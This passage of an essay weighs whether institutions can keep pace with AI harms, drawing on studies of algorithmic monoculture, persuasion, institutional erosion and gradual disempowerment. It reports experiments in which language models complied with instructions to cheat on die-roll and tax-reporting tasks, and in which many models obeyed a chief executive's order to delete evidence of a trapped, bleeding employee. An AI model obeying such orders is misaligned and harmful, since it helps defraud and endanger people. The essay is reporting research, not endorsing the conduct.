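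AI changed greatly over the same years. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission made its proposal. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a trend in which the longest machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete doubled in length about every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown almost 50-fold between the proposal and the Act's entry into force, and about 500-fold by the time enforcement against general-purpose models began. Those multiples measure the length of test tasks, and no one can convert them into a number of new moral problems. But the drafters of 2021 had not planned for a model like Claude Mythos Preview or an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

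The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations and reached a political agreement in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Parliaments can therefore respond to a surprise fairly quickly when they are already working on a bill. The Act also lets the Commission change the training-compute threshold for the strictest duties without a new law.

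AI companies were still subject to some European law while they waited. The bans took effect in February 2025, and data protection law applied throughout. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service and restored it about a month later with new privacy controls. The American government acted faster in June 2026, when it suspended foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 three days after the public release.

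These cases suggest that governments can stop a technology much faster than they can decide what rules should govern it. Italy acted under an existing law, and the American directive came without a detailed explanation. An emergency order can give officials time to make a proper decision, but they can also use it to avoid making one.

### Harms that make one another worse

A society that could handle each new harm separately might still fail to handle several at once. This is the idea behind Bales's polycrisis model, in which AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. These harms interact, so their total is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. That total is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, which in his usage includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

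Crises interact mostly by damaging society's ability to respond. Bales suggests that unemployment and inequality could produce unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 exhausted British hospitals at its peaks. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the worst effects and lose their reason to act. Disinformation could prevent the public from agreeing on what the problem is. A country weakened in these ways might need a month to recover from a cyberattack that would otherwise take a week.

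The model's assumptions are surprisingly moderate. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change stays slow enough for people to understand with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. His scenario requires new harms to begin before institutions have recovered from earlier ones. It doesn't require a century of change in a decade or a decisive advantage for one actor, though he thinks extreme concentration of power could result.

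Bales claims only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, and he acknowledges that some interactions could help. For instance, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Anyone estimating the probability of a polycrisis would have to include those effects.

### Whether slow adoption gives societies time

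Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, illustrates the distinction with law firms. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when most firms adopt the tool, which may take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to come "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay.

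This objection concerns the step from new technology to social change, not MacAskill and Moorhouse's premises about research. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic system, regulators and patients have that long to find its faults. The economic evidence has mostly favoured Narayanan and Kapoor so far. In May, Derek Thompson (2026) discussed the thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that he agreed with them about jobs, citing average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent.

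Thompson disagreed about danger. In a reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between jobs and misuse. Their forecast about jobs rests on slow diffusion, but a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI to attack one. For misuse, they argue instead that societies can build enough resilience for defenders to keep up with attackers. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt sudden economic upheaval than to doubt sudden attacks.

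It also gives less protection against moral disruption than against job losses, because individuals can start using a technology before institutions adopt it. Students used ChatGPT for essays long before most schools had a policy on it, and teachers had to decide immediately what counted as cheating. Cheating on essays is a much smaller matter than brain death, but people could also form attachments to AI companions, or act on AI medical advice, without waiting for an institution to adopt the technology.

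Slow diffusion can also delay defence against cyberattacks. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed an available patch. If AI finds flaws faster but hospitals update their machines no faster than before, attackers gain more than hospitals do. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that this is a reason to spend money on resilience, which they blame governments for neglecting. They prefer this to restricting AI companies, which they think would fail because rivals can match the best models within months.

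They consider a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The directive of June 2026, issued three weeks after they wrote, seems to do all three. If governments take more measures of this kind because institutions are slow, the gap in speed would damage democratic accountability even when the feared attack never came.

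Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to the latest model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised people who accepted their thesis merely because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, Claude Mythos does not refute it. A better test would be whether serious harms keep appearing before organisations have had time to adopt defences.

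### Whether AI can speed up the response

AI might also help societies correct themselves faster, which would undermine the premise that people and institutions fall behind. Legislators could use it to compare drafts, predict a rule's effects and summarise thousands of public comments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Project Glasswing has already produced large gains in defence.

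MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the help may come too late for some problems. AI could become able to help a group seize power before it can design a safeguard, and that group would then control the later, better AI. More ideas would not shorten some other delays, because politicians serve fixed terms, treaties require the consent of governments that distrust each other, and officials may be unable or unwilling to use the best advice. Officials already choose many advisers for loyalty, and could choose an AI system for the same reason.

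The history of brain death supports part of this reply. The Harvard committee drafted a definition of death in months, but Japan took almost thirty years to accept one in law, largely because the country's first heart transplant had made people distrust doctors. An AI system could have written the statute in a minute, and it might have explained the evidence to anyone who asked. But people who suspected the surgeons would have had little reason to trust a system the surgeons had chosen.

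Societies can sometimes avoid the race by agreeing on a rule before the technology arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), whichever country builds it first. A cautious government should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. But the bargain is attractive only while neither side knows who will build superintelligence first. A government that already had exclusive use of the best AI would have much less reason to sign.

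## How one widely used tool can multiply the same harm

Even when technology changes slowly, harms can spread faster than people can correct them, because one tool can do the same harm in many places at once. The EU's AI Act reflects this concern. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of the Act's explanatory passages, which states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". The best experiments on the effects of reach deal with shared errors, dishonest work that people delegate to machines, and persuasion.

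### Five employers and one hiring tool

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and a million qualified people apply to all five. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.1⁵, so about 10 people get no offer. If all five rely on one tool with the same error rate, they all reject the same 100,000 people.

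In both cases, each employer has an error rate of 10 per cent, and the five together make 500,000 wrongful rejections. An auditor who checked only one employer could not tell which case it was.

If the shared tool wrongly rejected only 5 per cent of qualified applicants, wrongful rejections would fall by half, but 50,000 people would still lose every chance. To reduce that number to 10, the tool would have to wrongly reject no more than one qualified applicant in 100,000.

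Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this reliance can also lower the average quality of decisions, even in normal conditions and even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

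In their model, two firms hire one candidate each. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use their own judgement, the second firm often gets its own first choice, because the two lists have different candidates at the top. Under the conditions of the proof, that first choice is better on average than the second choice on the same list.

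For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own judgement puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent. The figures below assume the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| Method | Average value of a list's first choice | Average value of both hires together |
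| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms use their own judgement | 7.14 | 12.41 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 7.36 | 12.36 |

Neither firm will give up the algorithm, because each does better with it whatever the other does. Yet together they end up worse off, by less than half of one per cent in this example. A much more accurate algorithm would turn that loss into a gain.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. But overall welfare is a sum, so it can be high even if the same people lose every time.

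### Whether different models make different mistakes

Employers could avoid sharing errors by using different tools, but only if the tools make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one comparison, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In another comparison, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices.

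More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that buyers who each choose one of the best models will get less variety than they would expect from the number of suppliers. But random choice is a weak baseline because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may give those answers more often for that reason.

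In the hiring example, even a small overlap between tools greatly increases the number of people rejected by every employer. Suppose the five employers buy five different tools, each of which still wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. The tools always give the same result for one applicant in ten and make independent mistakes about the rest. All five then reject the same 10,000 or so people, all but nine of them because of the overlap.

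Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable, and real employers want different things, so the simulation very likely overstates how many people would be shut out by shared errors.

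A second simulation showed some benefits of sharing a model. Thirty firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so half the applicants found work whatever tool the firms used. When every firm used the same model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. People who could apply to only a few firms were also at less of a disadvantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if the firms shared a model.

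Among the firms using AI, those sharing one randomly chosen model hired the weakest candidates. Firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, but in this case their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

When the number of jobs is fixed, shared errors change who is hired, but not how many people are. They are more dangerous in decisions such as lending, where wrongly refusing one applicant does not automatically free up a loan for someone else.

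Shared errors do not require privileged access, but they do require one dominant tool or several popular ones with the same faults. The developer of a dominant tool can correct an error once for everyone, but somebody has to notice it first. New York City's Local Law 144 makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, yet Kim and colleagues found little research comparing errors across firms. AI models may not be good at finding these errors either. When one model graded the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

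### Similar ideas from different models

The evidence is weaker for tasks without a correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models answer open-ended requests so similarly that they threaten human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example with several methods, all of which contradicted the description of two groups. They also objected that the earlier paper had compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, since two descriptions of time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a description of a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they do not claim to have settled whether the "hivemind" is real.

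They did find that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a dominant tool need not give everyone the same ideas if users or developers ask it for variety. But personalised answers can still contain the same mistake. In the hiring example, a tool could write a different rejection letter to each of the 100,000 applicants while rejecting them all for the same mistaken reason.

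### Asking a machine to cheat

A tool can also multiply harm by making dishonesty easier to request and by carrying out requests that a person would refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested both possibilities in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

In the first two main studies, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting all sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program do it. The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and made delegation optional. About half of those given the option took it. Honesty rates were very similar in the two studies.

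| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| They reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| They told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose a set of honest or dishonest examples to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell a lie or spell one out. The researchers counted all of the dial's seven settings except full accuracy as cheating, so the 15 per cent figure includes people who wanted only a little extra. The main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead.

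In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for people and those written for machines. However, the machines complied much more often than the human agents did. When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time. About half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying.

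In the fourth study, the tax on earnings went to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues found that 61 per cent of machine agents declared no income when told to, compared with 26 per cent of people. About a third of each group declared everything. The groups differed because many people declared part of the income, which the machines rarely did.

Across both tasks, 1,000 requests for full cheating would produce roughly 250 to 400 fully dishonest reports from human agents and 600 to 950 from machines. The number of requests may also rise, because a machine is cheaper to instruct than an employee. But participants could gain at most 25 cents in the die-roll task, and people may behave differently when they could lose their job or their freedom for committing fraud. In the third and fourth studies, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

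Köbis and colleagues also tested whether one warning could correct a model for all its users. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting was dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's background instructions, which a developer can set for everyone, or at the end of the user's request. The ban worked best at the end of the request, but it is hard to use there as a general remedy because someone would have to write a separate ban for every kind of task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest after any of the warnings, while the three newer models still mostly cheated after all but the most effective one.

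### How newer models respond to criminal orders

Developers can also train a model to refuse, and some newer models do. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026 with a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to see the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive told the model he had dealt with the employee permanently and ordered it to delete the man's messages.

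Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. Twelve of the 16 models deleted evidence in at least half their runs, and seven of those deleted it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 never deleted it. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, whereas GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, always obeyed. OpenAI's record shows that a developer can greatly change how its models respond to such an order, but newer models were not always better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview deleted the evidence in nine of its ten runs.

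This was a single invented scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Refusal in one setting also doesn't reliably predict refusal in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never helped to hide a violent crime, but it obeyed almost every request to cheat on the die rolls.

People don't need privileged access or a dominant tool to delegate wrongdoing to AI. All the models in both studies were available to ordinary customers or developers, and if one model refuses a request, a user can try another. Dominance affects the scale of the harm, because a tool most people rely on can make dishonesty less convenient by refusing, or remove the people who would once have objected by complying. Privileged access matters more for dangerous requests that only a less restricted version would carry out.

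Fraud is already illegal and courts know how to deal with it, so most of this wrongdoing is not an ethical crisis. The dial may pose a harder problem, because a manager who sets a goal of maximum profit and never asks for a false statement leaves investigators less evidence that he intended one.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion can be harmful even when it is legal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

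| Human persuaders | Change in attitude compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead in the next experiment.

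The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come mostly from writing speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so the accuracy of AI persuasion depends largely on whoever builds or instructs the model.

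In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

### Whether persuasion lasts, and who gains from it

None of these experiments measured votes, and most of the effect on attitudes faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a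 detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

An effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation could still matter in a close election if many people had such a conversation shortly before voting, when less of the immediate effect might have faded. But the participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign would have to persuade strangers to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with it, and most people ignore political messages. The experiments also did not cover face-to-face conversations or ones between people who already trust each other.

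The AI models in these experiments were publicly available, so this kind of persuasion does not require privileged access. One side in a campaign would have an advantage if only it could use such a model, but the two sides' efforts may largely cancel out if both have access. Cheap persuasion could then also help a small charity compete with a rich one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people could become better informed if the AI's claims were accurate. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

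Even if everyone has equal access to a model, its developer still decides what it will argue for. If the model produced stronger arguments for one side of a policy debate, that side would have an advantage even if both campaigns paid the same price. The developer's power grows as more people use the model, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The developer of a dominant model could introduce a slant for all its users at once, as easily as it could correct one.

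The experiments tested persuasion that somebody had requested, and did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, a slant in the most popular chatbot could gradually change public opinion without anyone running a campaign. If the effect of each conversation fades as quickly as it did in the experiments, most of the damage would disappear within months after the slant was corrected.

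## How AI could displace institutions gradually

Institutions help correct faults in widely used tools: researchers measure the faults, journalists expose them and courts award damages. But these institutions are adopting the same tools, and the argument's fifth premise is that they will eventually lose their functions. This could happen without anyone abolishing a court or closing a newspaper.

### Losing tasks, authority or purpose

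*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), borrows sociology's distinction between institutions and organisations. An institution, such as law or higher education, consists of norms and expectations that people in a field share. An organisation, such as a particular court or university, puts them into practice with staff, money and formal rules. A university can close without harming higher education, and it can also keep filling its lecture halls after employers have stopped trusting its degrees.

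Organisations also perform tasks, and a machine can take over a task without much effect on the institution. Saying that AI has superseded a court could therefore mean several things.

| | Court | University | Newspaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over tasks | Software drafts the judge's orders | Software marks essays | Software writes match reports |
| The institution loses authority | The judge signs whatever the software recommends | Employers trust an AI-run test more than a degree | Readers believe a chatbot over the paper's reporters |
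| The institution loses its purpose | People settle disputes by asking a tool who would win | Students see no point in learning what a tool can do | People no longer look to reporters to find out what officials did |

An institution can lose a task to technology and survive, as newspapers did when computers took over typesetting. Losing a purpose need not be bad either. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, which turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the vaccine succeeded. The premise concerns a worse case, in which an institution loses its authority or purpose to something that is not accountable to the public.

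### Damage from ordinary use

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens institutions even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it, partly by eroding expertise. When software seems good enough to replace a person's judgement, an employer under financial pressure will use it. The person then gets less practice and may never train a successor. Staff become less skilled even if the software is right, and finding its mistakes takes the skill they are losing.

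As evidence, they cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. People are poor judges of their own effort, and there is better evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the colon. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop, and the researchers did not count the patients whom AI helped.

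AI can also remove the points at which people question a decision. When an insurer's software rejects a claim, the patient may learn only that she has to pay. The staff who used to apply the rule can no longer see it or argue about it, because it is now inside the software. Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with the more exact point that AI may shift judgement from the doctor or official to the system's designers rather than replace it. This is the paper's most important idea for privileged control, because if thousands of offices use one model, its designers make choices that thousands of officials used to make separately.

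Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions sometimes need courage. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. A machine has no job or life to lose, and they think it has no reason to challenge the hierarchy above it. Rivasseau's experiment counts against the strongest form of that claim, because several models refused to destroy evidence of a violent crime. However, a developer can train the next version of a model to obey, an option Petrov's superiors did not have with him.

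The last mechanism, isolation, has the weakest evidence. People who ask AI instead of a colleague have fewer of the conversations in which they learn to trust one another and settle disagreements. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", useless AI-written work that one employee passes to another. Of the people who received it, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent less trustworthy. But people would probably also think less of a colleague who sent them bad work written without AI.

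### Courts, universities and newspapers

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who imposes a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended. She explains that her AI system balanced the aims of punishment in a way that nobody can know but everybody can rely on. The defendant cannot check the reasoning, and nobody can tell whether the next defendant would get the same sentence. They also doubt that a calculation can capture a factor such as "takes responsibility", which a judge must interpret from a person's story.

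This example fits older risk-scoring software better than language models, which will write pages of reasons on request. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer, so an appeal court could approve a persuasive explanation that had little to do with the decision. Human judges also rationalise, but not all in the same way, whereas a shared model could repeat one hidden bias in every courtroom.

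They expect university students to learn less when AI does their thinking, and researchers to drift towards questions with numerical answers. They also claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas, which is hard to maintain, at least in mathematics, after the proofs that AI models helped to produce in 2026. To show how AI destroys trust, they cite Northeastern University as a case of AI replacing professors. But the professor in that case still taught the course, and a student had complained that the professor used ChatGPT to prepare course materials. The case supports the narrower claim that students lose trust in teachers who use AI without telling them.

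The main danger they describe for the press is a flood of easily produced text, because readers have limited attention and refuting a false story takes far more work than producing one. They also repeat a warning that AI models get worse when developers train them on too much AI output, though newer models have kept improving.

Newspapers could also lose income to AI even if it produced no false stories. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when they saw an AI summary, and in 15 per cent when they did not. A chatbot cannot attend a council meeting, so it still depends on reporters for that news. But if readers get the news from the chatbot, the newspaper may not earn enough to employ the reporters.

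### What AI should be compared with

In January 2026 Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold everyone to account, and that real institutions fall well short of this. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but they do not measure AI's effects against that record.

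The objection is strongest where people now get no help. A tenant who faces eviction and cannot afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect AI advice and no advice. Perlman therefore wants to judge each use of AI by its benefits and drawbacks. He disclosed that Claude helped him draft the response, and his law school is enthusiastic about AI, but neither fact makes the objection wrong.

A tool that helps each litigant can still harm the court they all use. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, expects AI to help people bring claims they would otherwise have abandoned, and expects this to put the delivery of justice at risk. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year and can decide only that many. If AI raises the number it receives to 1,300, the backlog grows by 300 a year. After three years a new case has to wait almost 11 months, which may leave every litigant worse off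 despite being better prepared.

It is unclear how far this has happened. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* examines a draft paper by Shah and Levy about people who represent themselves in American federal courts. It finds a hint in their data that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer, although Shah and Levy do not draw that conclusion. In a report on the legal industry, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI may make legal documents cheaper without making it easier for clients to get the results they want.

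Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* describes academic journals, newspapers and legislators receiving more AI-written text than people can read. These institutions had relied on the effort of writing to keep the volume down. Some closed their submissions, as the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* did in 2023 before reopening within a month. Others now use AI to manage the volume. An institution may therefore hand tasks to AI because its staff cannot keep up with the text other people's AI produces, even if it doesn't expect the work to be better or cheaper.

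Perlman's abstract discusses only generative AI. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, an interview with Hartzog and Silbey, Hendrix (2026) notes that their argument also covers predictive tools and automated decisions. In their best example of harm, which comes from that category, software used by the Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud and left them without recourse. Strict laws and unsympathetic officials also contributed to the scandal. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually exposed it, and the government resigned in January 2021, years after the first families had lost their benefits.

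In his review for Jotwell, law professor Paul Horwitz calls Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey are right to treat institutions as social processes, in which people learn roles and accept rules, not just as producers of verdicts or graduates. But he doubts that AI started the decline of institutions. In 2020, reporters at *The New York Times* demanded a say over the separate opinion pages, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles, and suspects that AI only speeds up that decline. If he is right, a further fall in public trust would not by itself be evidence against AI.

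Perlman's objection defeats the claim that AI is a death sentence for institutions, because that claim ignores both their existing faults and their ability to adapt. Hartzog and Silbey themselves describe how law schools adapted when commercial legal databases offered them a discount for training students on their products. The schools helped build free public databases instead. Two narrower claims still hold, and neither depends on institutions having worked well in the past. People who stop practising a skill become worse at checking the machine that replaced them, and automation can move public decisions to private designers.

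### Why institutions have needed people

Hartzog and Silbey worry that institutions will do their work badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which institutions may work very efficiently but no longer serve people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on healthy, educated workers has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools even if no voter asks for them. That reason weakens as AI does more of the work. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any group of people planning it.

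People earn money mainly by working, then spend it on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues report that wages and other payments for labour equal about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A café serves workers because they can buy coffee with their wages. If companies replace workers with AI, that money goes elsewhere, and businesses have more reason to serve whoever receives it.

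Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to faster competitors that do not. People and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI seems likely to replace, so fewer skilled people are available when companies choose between people and AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might stay comfortable, or even become richer, while losing their influence over what the economy produces. In their extreme case, people could not afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

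People still decide which stories, songs and opinions to create and pass on. AI could produce art, and even companionship, more cheaply than people can and tailor both to each person's tastes. An idea might then spread because AI systems tend to generate and recommend it, even if it harms the people who adopt it.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without a coup, and the state could keep holding elections, but it would risk less by ignoring the public.

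Losses of influence in one area then cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The laws they obtain let them replace more workers, which gives them more money. Citizens might ordinarily use the state to restrain the companies, or the press to restrain the state, but they would be losing influence over all three at once. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

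AI could displace institutions gradually even if no one had privileged access to it. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power might pass to the AI systems themselves. But if one company's tool did most of the work and the company kept control of the tool, the power would pass to the company.

### A simple bargaining model

Economists often explain political rights as the result of a bargain, in which rulers make concessions because refusing would cost them more. A basic version shows how AI could change the bargain. A government that cares only about output will make a concession if

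p × s > c

Here c is the cost of the concession as a share of output, s is the share of output that would stop if people withdrew their cooperation, and p is the chance that they would. Suppose the concession costs 10 per cent of output. If a general strike would stop 80 per cent of output, the government should give way once it thinks the chance of a strike is above 12.5 per cent. If AI has reduced the loss to 20 per cent, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. If the loss is below 10 per cent, no threat to strike will persuade this government.

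Today s is much higher than labour's 60 per cent share of income. A general strike would stop most production, well beyond 60 per cent, because most machines need operators. A few human jobs can keep s high for a long time. If a port automated everything except crane repair, the repairers could still close it. Bargaining power might therefore pass gradually to fewer and fewer workers, until the last group suddenly loses it when AI takes over the last essential job.

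*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the danger to the politics of oil. Governments with large oil revenues need less tax from their citizens, and many have given them few rights. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. The comparison suggests that the outcome depends most on how secure people's rights are before the government stops needing their work.

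### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The history of forced labour is a serious problem for the argument, because rulers and owners have often needed people's work without giving them any influence. Plantation owners in the American South controlled enslaved workers by violence. The Soviet government needed almost every adult to work but did not hold free elections. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even abhorrent systems have relied on people, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs. That collapse can take several generations, so a system's reliance on people protects them only weakly, but losing that protection would still make things worse.

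People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies protect them well, partly because so many of them vote. If voting and property rights survive, the public could tax AI companies or own shares in them and live on the income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep their wealth this way for a time. The main question is whether the law can keep restraining powerful people and companies that no longer need anyone else. The example of pensioners doesn't answer it, because workers have their own reasons to protect pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

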